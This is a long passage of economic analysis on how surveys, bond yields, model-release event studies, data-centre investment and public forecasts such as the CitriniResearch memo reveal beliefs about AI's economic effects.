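Inflation experiments suggest that studies of how AI news affects saving should measure people's uncertainty as well as their expectations. In 2023 Dimitris Georgarakos and co-authors gave European households information that changed how much inflation they expected and how uncertain they were about it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko report that greater uncertainty led people to move money out of retirement accounts into savings they could reach quickly, and to look for work more actively. Higher expected inflation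 had the opposite effects. News about AI could easily make people both expect more job losses and feel less certain about them. Researchers who measured only expected job losses might attribute a change in saving to the wrong belief.

### From 39% to 44% in a month

Public expectations sometimes change without any intervention by researchers. In a September 2026 Morning Consult survey of 7,613 American adults, 44% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August, according to NDTV. The second survey ran from 17 to 24 September, and this answer changed more than any other, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

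AI was prominent in the news in between. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic insiders had just publicly warned that AI could end humanity this decade, while most people still found AI only modestly useful. The warnings were about danger, but someone who heard them might well conclude that AI would soon be capable of great discoveries. Also in September, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That is closer to what the survey asked about, but some respondents may have answered before hearing of it.

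Anthropic released an interactive tool for exploring economic scenarios on 9 September, and 23,075 people from 146 countries completed its quiz within 48 hours. That is a lot of people for a forecasting tool, but far too few to directly change the results of a national survey by five points.

The rise is probably too large to be ordinary sampling error. With random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points, even if only half of each sample had answered the question. But the respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the September group could have differed from the August group in ways that weighting by age, education or income doesn't correct. This was also the largest change among many questions, and the largest of many changes is likely to owe more to luck than the others.

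The public's five-point rise on Nobel-level discoveries is close to what Carroll's model would predict if the staff of AI companies stood in for the experts, but the match looks like a coincidence. The surveys were about five weeks apart, and at the rate Carroll estimated, 11% of the gap between the two groups should close in that time. The public and Anthropic's staff were 52 points apart, so the public should have moved by about six points. The same calculation fails for growth. In August the public's answers implied growth of 5.4% and the staff's implied 17.1%, so the public's figure should have risen by 1.3 percentage points, but it rose by 0.2, to 5.6%. Journalists also couldn't have reported the staff's answers in September, because Sacher and colleagues didn't publish them until 16 October.

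Even if the rise is real, two surveys can't show what caused it. The warnings, the mathematics, new products and conversations at work all came in September, between the two surveys, and there is no group of Americans who missed just one of them to compare with everyone else. Asking people what they had read would help a little, but those who follow AI news probably had higher expectations to begin with.

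More frequent surveys could at least narrow down when opinion changes. Anthropic plans to repeat its Public Record survey, which reached 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Berkowitz reports that a smaller index of opinion about AI will appear every month from December 2026. If expectations were flat for weeks before a major result in mathematics and jumped in the days after it, that result would become a much more likely cause. Surveying the same people each time would also rule out a different mix of respondents as the cause of the change.

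The surveys could also include an experiment. Suppose researchers showed a random half of respondents a story about an AI discovery, and among people who hadn't already heard of it, the story raised the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by ten percentage points. If 30% of adults had come across the story in the news that month, it could account for about three points of a rise in the national share, assuming people respond to a story in the news as they do to one in a survey.

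## What bond yields and investment reveal about expectations

Economists have long used bond prices to measure expected inflation, and since 2023 several have tried to use them to measure expectations about AI. Investors have money at stake, unlike people who answer surveys, and bond prices change every day, whereas a survey panel may answer a question twice in nine months.

### How two bonds reveal expected inflation

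The main difference between ordinary and inflation-protected US Treasury bonds is that ordinary bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, while payments on protected bonds rise with consumer prices. A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures. If the ordinary ten-year bond yields 4.5% and the protected one yields 2.2% on top of inflation, the two pay about the same when inflation averages 2.3%. Investors who expect 3% inflation have reason to sell the ordinary bond and buy the protected one, which widens the gap between the yields. Economists interpret this gap as the inflation rate investors expect.

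The gap in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds is an imperfect measure of expected inflation. Some investors accept a lower return on the protected bonds to avoid inflation surprises, and buyers want a slightly higher return on them because they are harder to sell quickly. But the two bonds are so alike that expected inflation explains most of the gap.

No such pair of bonds exists for AI, because no Treasury bond pays more if AGI arrives, so the argument has to be less direct. The yield on an inflation-protected bond is a *real* interest rate, the return after inflation, and it depends on how much people want to save. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich by 2040 has less reason to save for that year.

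### What sets the real interest rate

At a real interest rate r, a saver who gives up one dollar of spending today can spend 1 + r dollars next year. The saver may value next year's dollars less, because of impatience, because of a chance of not being alive, or because they expect to be richer by then and to need the money less. The interest rate has to make up for all of this, so savers are content with what they save when:

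1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − d) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here ρ is impatience, d is the chance that humanity goes extinct during the year, C₀ and C₁ are spending this year and next, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who spends twice as much.

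Suppose that the logarithm of spending growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance v. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives, approximately:

r = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²v

The last term is negative because uncertainty makes people save more. A bad year hurts them more than an equally good year helps, so they put money aside in case a bad one comes. The table shows examples with γ = 2 and impatience of 1% a year.

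| What savers expect | Growth in spending | Standard deviation of growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 1% | 2% | 0 | 2.9% |
| Fast growth | 5% | 2% | 0 | 10.9% |
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Fast but very uncertain growth | 5% | 20% | 0 | 3.0% |

The last row matters for AI because it shows that savers who expected 5% growth but were extremely unsure of it would accept almost the same interest rate as savers in normal times.

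### Why both utopia and extinction should raise rates

People who expect AI to transform the world soon tend to predict enormous wealth, human extinction or some chance of each. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), pointed out that either prospect should push real interest rates up, since neither the very rich nor the dead need savings. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. So either investors had good reason to think that such AI was decades away, or they were badly underestimating it. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the information available to investors.)

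The three economists set out the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They counted AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or caused extinction. With impatience of 1% and a γ of only 1, growth of 30% implies a real interest rate of 31%. They also tested the link between growth and real rates against data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-protected bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Across 89 countries, real rates tended to rise when surveyed professional forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts.

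This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The United States has sold inflation-protected bonds only since 1997, which gives fewer than three separate decades to compare, and none of these countries has grown at anything like 30%. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions to the theory. If people care only about having more than their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. An extra dollar also keeps its value if AI keeps inventing things that people badly want to buy, such as treatments that add decades to life. In both cases fast growth wouldn't raise rates, although a risk of extinction still would.

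By March 2026, the 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within the normal range and nothing like the rate one would see if investors shared the views of AI common in San Francisco. He thought rates could rule out that investors confidently expected 30% growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected 5%.

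Even a considerable chance of transformative AI would have a modest effect on a long-term rate. If investors see a 20% chance that AI will either kill everyone or make money pointless within 30 years, the risk is about 0.74% a year, which by the equation adds only 0.74 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Rates have moved by more than that for ordinary reasons, so a real rate of 2.75% is compatible with investors taking transformative AI seriously but thinking it unlikely. That rate would be much harder to reconcile with a 50% chance by 2033, which would add about ten points to a seven-year rate. Metaculus's median date for AGI was about as early, but someone can expect AGI by then without expecting it to make money pointless.

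Share prices can react quickly to stories about AI, as a sell-off in February 2026 seemed to show, but they are no easier to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, which lowers their value today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

### Thirty model releases

Interest rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and wars. In May 2026, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts blamed inflation, changing expectations about the Federal Reserve and borrowing for AI, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt markets since January. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls explain in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (2026)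 that such borrowing adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors must absorb. AI borrowing can therefore raise yields even if bond buyers' expectations about growth haven't changed.

One way around this is to look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases. An extended revision from July 2026 covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the first ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If investors thought AI mattered only for a few companies' profits, a new model would give them little reason to pay more or less for a government bond.

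Around AI model releases, bond yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) from their level thirty trading days before the release, and they were still lower six weeks after it. The falls typically began two to three weeks before the release. Andrews and Farboodi note that outsiders sometimes get early access to models, as METR did with GPT-4.5. METR got access only seven days early, though, so rumours might explain why yields began falling before then.

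Some models disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by how Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved in the 15 trading days on either side. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress, but the change around the other 13 was small enough to be chance.

### Could it be luck?

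Bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, and 30 releases is a small sample. The releases were also close together, with 16 of the 30 in 2025. The 31-day windows around them add up to about 930 trading days, but the period had only about 800, so some windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that allows one day's change in yields to be attributed to several releases, and then tested in two ways whether the result could be due to chance.

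In the first test, they drew fake release dates at random 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how often the fake dates gave a change as large as the real dates did. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random, which may be wrong because one lab's release can prompt another's. The second test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and shifting the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It leaves out releases after early July 2025 because the shift requires enough later data.

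The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no effect. These probabilities are adjusted because the researchers looked at many bonds, which makes an extreme result more likely to occur by chance.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
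| 17 with good news, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with good news, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with bad news, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A third test used the size of the Metaculus revisions as well as their direction. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more around releases where the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount. For ten-year protected bonds, the rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over the longer window it dropped to 0.22, which could easily be chance.

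GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into safe bonds. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, barely changes the results. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes the results statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. The falls in yields around good-news releases remain significant for long maturities after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the general mood of the news.

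This is decent evidence of a link, but it is weaker than it looks from the smallest numbers in the table. Other events in the three weeks before and after a release could affect both bond traders and Metaculus forecasters. The share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the labs, did not change consistently around the same releases. It would be odd if the release of Claude 3 mattered more to buyers of government bonds than to Nvidia's shareholders. However, Nvidia's share price is so volatile that a real effect might be impossible to see.

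### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the interest-rate equation to work out what investors might have learned. They looked at interest rates for years at least a decade away, when AI should have had time to affect the economy. The prices of a ten-year bond and a twenty-year bond, for example, together imply an interest rate for the decade in between. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, relative to other dates.

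The equation multiplies expected growth in spending by γ, so with γ = 2 and no change in the chance of extinction, expected growth must have fallen by half of 0.098 points, or 0.049 points a year. If expected growth didn't change, the yearly chance of extinction must have fallen by the full 0.098 points. The equation treats limitless plenty the same way as extinction, because a bond is worthless to its owner in both cases.

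Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but it should lower them more for distant years than for nearer ones. If investors don't know whether growth will permanently be 2% or 4%, the possible outcomes get further apart every year. Rates fell by about the same amount at all horizons beyond ten years, so Andrews and Farboodi think uncertainty played little part.

Added up over 30 releases, the changes would amount to a fall in expected growth of 1.47 points a year, more than half of a normal growth rate, or a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of extinction or plenty. For the second to be true, investors must have started by believing the yearly chance was at least 2.93%, which means about 59% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought the chance was that high in November 2022, when most of them had never used a chatbot. News between the releases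 may have pushed their beliefs back up, but the totals are still a good reason to doubt the simple model, and Andrews and Farboodi also consider others.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Taken literally, the equation implies that faster AI progress made investors expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Either is possible. Some economists think firms could adopt AI that replaces workers without making the economy much more productive. Investors may also have seen each new model as evidence that AI was a useful office product and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

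A smaller perceived chance of extreme outcomes can't fully explain the fall in yields, however. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so if investors had only come to fear it less, the prices of both should have risen in the same proportion. Instead, at maturities of nine years and more, ordinary bonds gained more. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation in the long run.

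AI could also make the economy grow faster without the people who buy safe bonds sharing in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. AI makes shareholders richer, while people who live on their wages fear for their jobs and want safe savings. The price of a bond depends on how much its buyers expect to be able to spend, and these buyers expect to be worse off. Wealthy people also save much of any extra money, so a boom that enriches them can lower interest rates even if nobody becomes poorer, as in Ricardo Caballero's model of AI investment.

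The last explanation is that AI makes the US government more likely to pay its debts in full. The economist Hanno Lustig makes this case with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows slightly faster still, because people move into higher tax brackets. Much government spending hardly changes with growth, because it depends on the number of old people or on annual budgets. According to official rules of thumb, spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of revenue lost to slower growth.

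In one calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the government's $32 trillion of debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If investors fully believed in that growth, yields would fall by about 70 basis points. Falls of around ten basis points would therefore require expected growth to rise by less than 0.02 percentage points, a much smaller change in expectations than the other explanations require. The calculation already allows for faster growth to raise interest rates in the usual way. However, it assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue for spending or tax cuts, although tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

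Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. If investors had become less worried about the government failing to pay, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around good-news releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. Yields on corporate bonds fell too, although the US government doesn't guarantee them. However, the price of default insurance may not reflect the milder risk that inflation erodes the debt, and corporate yields tend to follow Treasury yields.

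None of these explanations shows why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. The probability on Metaculus that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases, and still rose by 0.5 points around the other 13. This evidence comes mostly from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters already put the probability above 95% by late 2023.

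### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in that study are closed, so customers can use them only through the company. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run or modify it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many more open-weight releases to the original version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. Its sample had 24 closed models and 23 open ones, and the open ones came from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Yields on long-term bonds fell by about ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by about ten around the open ones. Across all the releases, the effect was roughly zero.

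This makes the implausibly large totals much less puzzling, since the effects of the two kinds of release on yields cancel out. It also makes it less likely that investors were responding to AI capabilities themselves, because open and closed models are similar technology. Open models were usually somewhat less capable, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields based on a model's performance or its distance from the best model available.

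The contrast fits the explanation about who gains from AI. A closed model's profits go mainly to its owner, while an open one lets many firms use AI cheaply, so bond buyers might expect a larger share of the benefits. The explanation about safer government debt fits less well, since cheap open models should also raise growth and tax revenue, and so lower yields. But firms might borrow more to build their own systems around open models, which would raise yields even if beliefs about who gains stayed the same.

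The two studies disagree. Andrews and Farboodi emphasise a difference between releases after which the Metaculus date moved earlier and those after which it moved later, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta's and DeepSeek's releases to their sample, the difference remained but was less significant. Björkegren is also less sure of the rise around open releases than of the gap between open and closed ones. With a few dozen overlapping events, two reasonable choices of sample can lead to different conclusions. More releases should help resolve the disagreement.

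In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked why the natural rate of interest in the United States had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had raised his estimate of it modestly because of higher productivity, and expected AI to push it up. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thought AI would hold inflation down, which would allow lower rates.

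Christensen and Rudebusch found that four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points over the three-day windows around AI releases. So news from AI releases doesn't explain the rise. They took their approach to AI news from the same two studies, so their result is more a check on the method than new evidence. The short windows make it less likely that unrelated news caused the falls, and their estimates remove some of the other influences on bond yields.

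### What data-centre spending implies

Spending by technology companies points to much bolder expectations. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculated how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending. They assumed that a company keeps buying equipment until the last machine just pays for itself. In their model, a company whose equipment becomes twice as productive wants twice as much of it.

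The calculation needs the amount of equipment the companies started with. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it needs replacing each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced old equipment, the companies had $620 billion of it. Suppose they then want x times as much. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock once, expand it to x times its size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

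total spending = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x)

Total spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. Solving the equation gives x = 2.69, so the companies are investing as if AI had made their equipment about 2.7 times as productive. The 2027 figure is the Wachters' estimate, because no company had issued formal guidance for that year, but x would still be about 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched 2026.

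Since AI is still a small part of the economy, this boom alone would add only about 5% to US GDP by 2030. The paper also has hypothetical scenarios in which AI adds 20% or 58%, which assume one or two further booms of the same size in 2029 and 2030. The current spending isn't evidence for these further booms. Wachter and Wachter gave each one a 50% chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

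Even the 2.7 figure measures what managers believe, as Wachter and Wachter say, and managers may be wrong. Telecoms companies, for example, laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. A race can also lead to too much investment even when no company misjudges the technology. If five companies each expect to win half the market, each can justify building its own data centres, but their plans can't all succeed. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter agreed that it was an assumption that the investment was rational, though she thought large American companies had a good record of allocating capital.

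Investment also depends on both the probability of success and the size of the payoff, and spending figures cannot separate the two. A data centre that costs $100 million is worth building if it will certainly bring in $125 million, and equally worth building if it has a one in four chance of bringing in $500 million. A company's spending may therefore reflect a small chance of a very large payoff, which makes it hard to infer a timeline from that spending.

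### Whether the two groups really disagree

Bond investors might expect the same AI transformation as technology company managers and still pay almost the same price for bonds as before. Wachter and Wachter calculated that their scenarios would raise interest rates only slightly. With risk aversion of 3, the real rate rises from 3.6% without AI to 4.0% after one further boom and 4.2% after two. Growth in their model comes in rare jumps that people can't count on, so it gives them much less reason to stop saving than steady growth of 30% a year would. They add that faster growth could make government debt safer and reduce the rise in Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

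Executives and bondholders may nonetheless hold different beliefs about AI. A few executives decide how much the five companies spend, and they hear from engineers who see the next models early. Pension funds, banks, central banks and foreign governments own Treasury bonds, and many hold them for safety or because of regulations, whatever they think about AI.

Bond yields may be slow to reflect the beliefs of a small group, even if that group is right. People who expect an AI boom could in theory correct the price of long-term bonds by betting against them, but they may be too few to move a $32 trillion market, and the bet could lose money for years before it paid off. People who expect extinction have even less reason to bet, since they could profit only if other investors became frightened first.

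### Compared with measuring inflation

Bond prices are a much poorer measure of expectations about AI than of expected inflation. If investors expect more inflation, the gap between yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds should widen, and economists broadly agree on how to interpret it. They don't agree on whether expectations of AI progress should raise or lower real yields. A fall in real yields could mean that investors expect less growth, or that they expect more growth but think the gains will go to others. Economists can also compare the inflation that bond prices implied with actual inflation, but they can't yet make that comparison for the effects of AI in the 2040s.

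Real rates below 3% are strong evidence that the investors who hold most of the money in the bond market don't expect 30% growth or extinction within a few years. The studies of model releases give some reason to think investors see AI as important for the whole economy, but they don't show what investors expect it to do. Neither kind of evidence can distinguish an investor who expects AGI in 2035 from one who expects it in 2050.

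The Treasury could make a better measure possible by selling a bond whose payments rose with GDP. The gap between its yield and that of an inflation-protected bond would give a rough estimate of the growth investors expected, regardless of who received the gains. Economists could then check how the gap changed when a new AI model came out. They would still have to allow for the extra return investors want for taking on recession risk, and Wachter and Wachter expect AI to raise the return investors demand for taking risks.

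## Published forecasts as signals that everyone sees

Readers of a published forecast may learn something about AI, and they also learn what their competitors, customers and fellow investors have just read. Economists call information a *public signal* if everyone sees it and knows that others see it. Such a signal can affect *higher-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about what other people believe. For example, a trader who plans to sell a share next week values it at whatever other people will pay for it then. The trader may think a gloomy forecast about AI is wrong and still sell after reading it, because other traders have read it too.

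### Guessing what others will guess

John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick. Morris and Shin turned this idea into a model in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002).

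Each person in the model chooses an action, a, such as a price to pay for a share. They want it to be close to the truth, θ, and also close to the average action of everyone else, ā. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on matching the others. Their best choice is:

a = (1 − r) × E(θ) + r × E(ā)

E means the person's best estimate. Everyone sees the same public forecast, y, and each person has private information, x, such as their own research. The public forecast has precision α and the private information has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who only wanted to be right would estimate θ as (αy + βx)/(α + β).

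Now suppose everyone puts a weight w on the public forecast and 1 − w on their own information. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, so the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ. Putting this into the first equation gives:

a = rwy + (1 − rw) × E(θ)

Private information enters only through E(θ), where its weight is β/(α + β). Its total weight is therefore (1 − rw)β/(α + β), and this has to equal 1 − w, because everyone is using the same rule. Solving for w gives:

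w = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

If public and private information are equally precise and nobody cares about matching others, the weight people put on public information (w) is 0.5. If the weight they put on matching others (r) is 0.75, w rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

For example, suppose a software company's shares are worth $100, but a widely read forecast about AI competition values them at $60. Investors' own research is just as precise as the forecast and averages $100. Investors who care only about the true value will value the shares at $80 on average. If r is 0.75, the average is $68.

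Higher-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe, explain the extra $12. An investor whose own research gives a value of $100 averages that with the published $60 and estimates $80. They expect other people's research to average $80 too, so they expect others to estimate $70. They expect others to think that others estimate $65, and so on. Each further guess is closer to the published figure, and investors who care more about matching the crowd give these guesses more weight. All the investors are reasoning sensibly, but 80% of the forecast's error ends up in the price instead of 50%.

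Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public forecast can sometimes leave people further from the truth on average. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this hardly ever happens, even in their own model. It requires:

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75. So a small improvement in the public forecast does harm only if the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information. The table shows the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth, with private precision set to 1.

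| Precision of the public forecast | Squared error when r is 0.75 | Squared error if people only want to be right |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-eighth of private precision | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Half of private precision | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal to private precision | 0.68 | 0.50 |

When a forecast is as precise as people's own information, they put too much weight on it but are still better off with it. When it is less than half as precise, they are worse off than with no forecast. Svensson thought central banks' forecasts were easily precise enough to help, since central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private investor does.

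In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong welcomed the reply for opening a debate about the size of the effect. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) found that the case against public information becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly.

Svensson's reassurance applies better to some AI forecasts than others. METR's measurements are probably more precise than anything most readers could work out for themselves. But anyone can publish an AI forecast, and a vivid essay may add almost nothing to what an investment fund's analysts already know. The desire to match others is also strong for a trader who will sell next week but weak for a tax adviser deciding whether to train a clerk.

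How quickly people react to public information may depend on when they see that others have noticed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download on 20 January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the model's use and outside analyses had circulated. Investors may have been waiting for others to react, but the analyses also contained new information. Prices moved almost at once when a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out. There was plenty of other news in both periods, so the difference in timing is only suggestive.

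### A memo from 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, free to read online. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak, even though AI has exceeded every expectation. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too.

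The memo names real companies. ServiceNow, which charges per user for its software, loses licences as its customers cut staff. AI agents compare twenty delivery apps for every meal, which wipes out DoorDash's advantage of being the app already on people's phones. Agents also avoid card fees by paying in digital currencies, which hurts Mastercard and especially American Express. Loans to software companies then default, and by the end lenders are worrying about the $13 trillion mortgage market, because well-paid borrowers have lost their jobs.

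CitriniResearch called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in the second sentence and gave it no probability. It ended the memo by saying that some of the events certainly wouldn't happen.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) reported much larger share-price falls for some of the companies in the memo.

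| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Part in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | None |
| CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company | 9.9% | None |
| American Express | 7.2% | Hit hardest of the card companies |
| DoorDash | At least 6% | Main example of a delivery app in trouble |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Loses business as agents avoid card fees |
| Visa | 4.5% | Falls with Mastercard, then partly recovers |

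### How much the memo explains

Investors had several other reasons to sell. President Trump had announced a 10% tariff on Friday, after the Supreme Court ruled against his earlier tariffs, and raised it to 15% on Saturday. On Monday, Anthropic said in a post that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The same day, the writer Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies in the software industry.

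Technology shares had also been falling for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces the series of sell-offs to 30 January, when Anthropic released add-ons that adapt Claude to sales, marketing and other office work. Shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers, estate agents and logistics firms had fallen in turn.

The memo probably explains very little of IBM's fall, the largest of the day. It doesn't mention IBM, while Anthropic's post about COBOL directly concerned IBM's business. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of share prices around 24 February, found that prices fell most among companies whose revenue was most threatened by faster modernisation of old systems, which also points to the COBOL post. CrowdStrike's fall is also hard to attribute to the memo.

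The evidence is much stronger for the card and delivery companies. Tariffs might reduce spending and so hurt American Express, but they are unlikely to explain why its shares fell six percentage points more than the market in one day. The three card companies also fell in the order that the memo describes, American Express the most and Visa the least. That order would occur by chance one time in six, and bad economic news might hurt American Express more because it lends to its customers. Still, no other news that weekend was specifically about card fees and food delivery.

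It is harder to say how the memo had this effect, since it contained no new facts. Some investors may have met an argument they hadn't considered, and others may have reacted to how the market was responding. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a market commentary published at midday on the Monday, called the memo the apparent cause of the fall, although he had seen only news articles about it. He noted that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and risen briefly before it fell. Both the memo and the tariffs had been public since the weekend, so their publication alone did not start the selling. Traders watching one another could have started it, and so could the COBOL post.

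*When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, by the economist Paul Krugman, compares the episode to the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, which convinced some listeners that Martians had landed. Investors in 2026 knew they were reading fiction, but traders who expect others to sell have a reason to sell even if they don't believe the story.

James van Geelen, who founded CitriniResearch, gave much the same account. He said the memo had become a focus for investors who were already worried, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. He added that he would not have made it free if he had expected shares to move. In Morris and Shin's terms, a memo for paying subscribers would have been closer to private information.

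All this suggests that the memo set off most of that day's unusual fall in card and delivery shares, contributed to the fall in software shares, and caused only part of the market's 1% drop. Investors might have ignored the memo if they had not already spent three weeks looking for businesses that AI might hurt next.

### The rebuttals

The most detailed answer to the memo came two days later in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which Frank Flight wrote for the trading firm Citadel Securities. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. He also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper for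 some tasks.

Flight's main economic objection was that total output has to equal total spending. If AI makes the economy produce more, then consumers, companies, governments or foreigners must be buying more. Falling wages alone don't change this, because owners of companies spend or invest their profits. For demand to collapse, AI would have to replace nearly all workers while governments did almost nothing and investment opportunities ran out.

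This is a good objection to the first part of the memo, in which output booms while the consumer economy shrinks, because investment would have to grow enormously to make up for the lost consumption. The objection doesn't rule out the later part, in which output falls as well, since the same accounting holds in a recession. The figures on job advertisements are weak evidence about 2028, though they do count against the memo's claim that a wave of AI layoffs was starting in early 2026.

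Workers could do badly even if Flight is right about demand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to early industrial Britain, where output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated. Economists call this Engels' pause.

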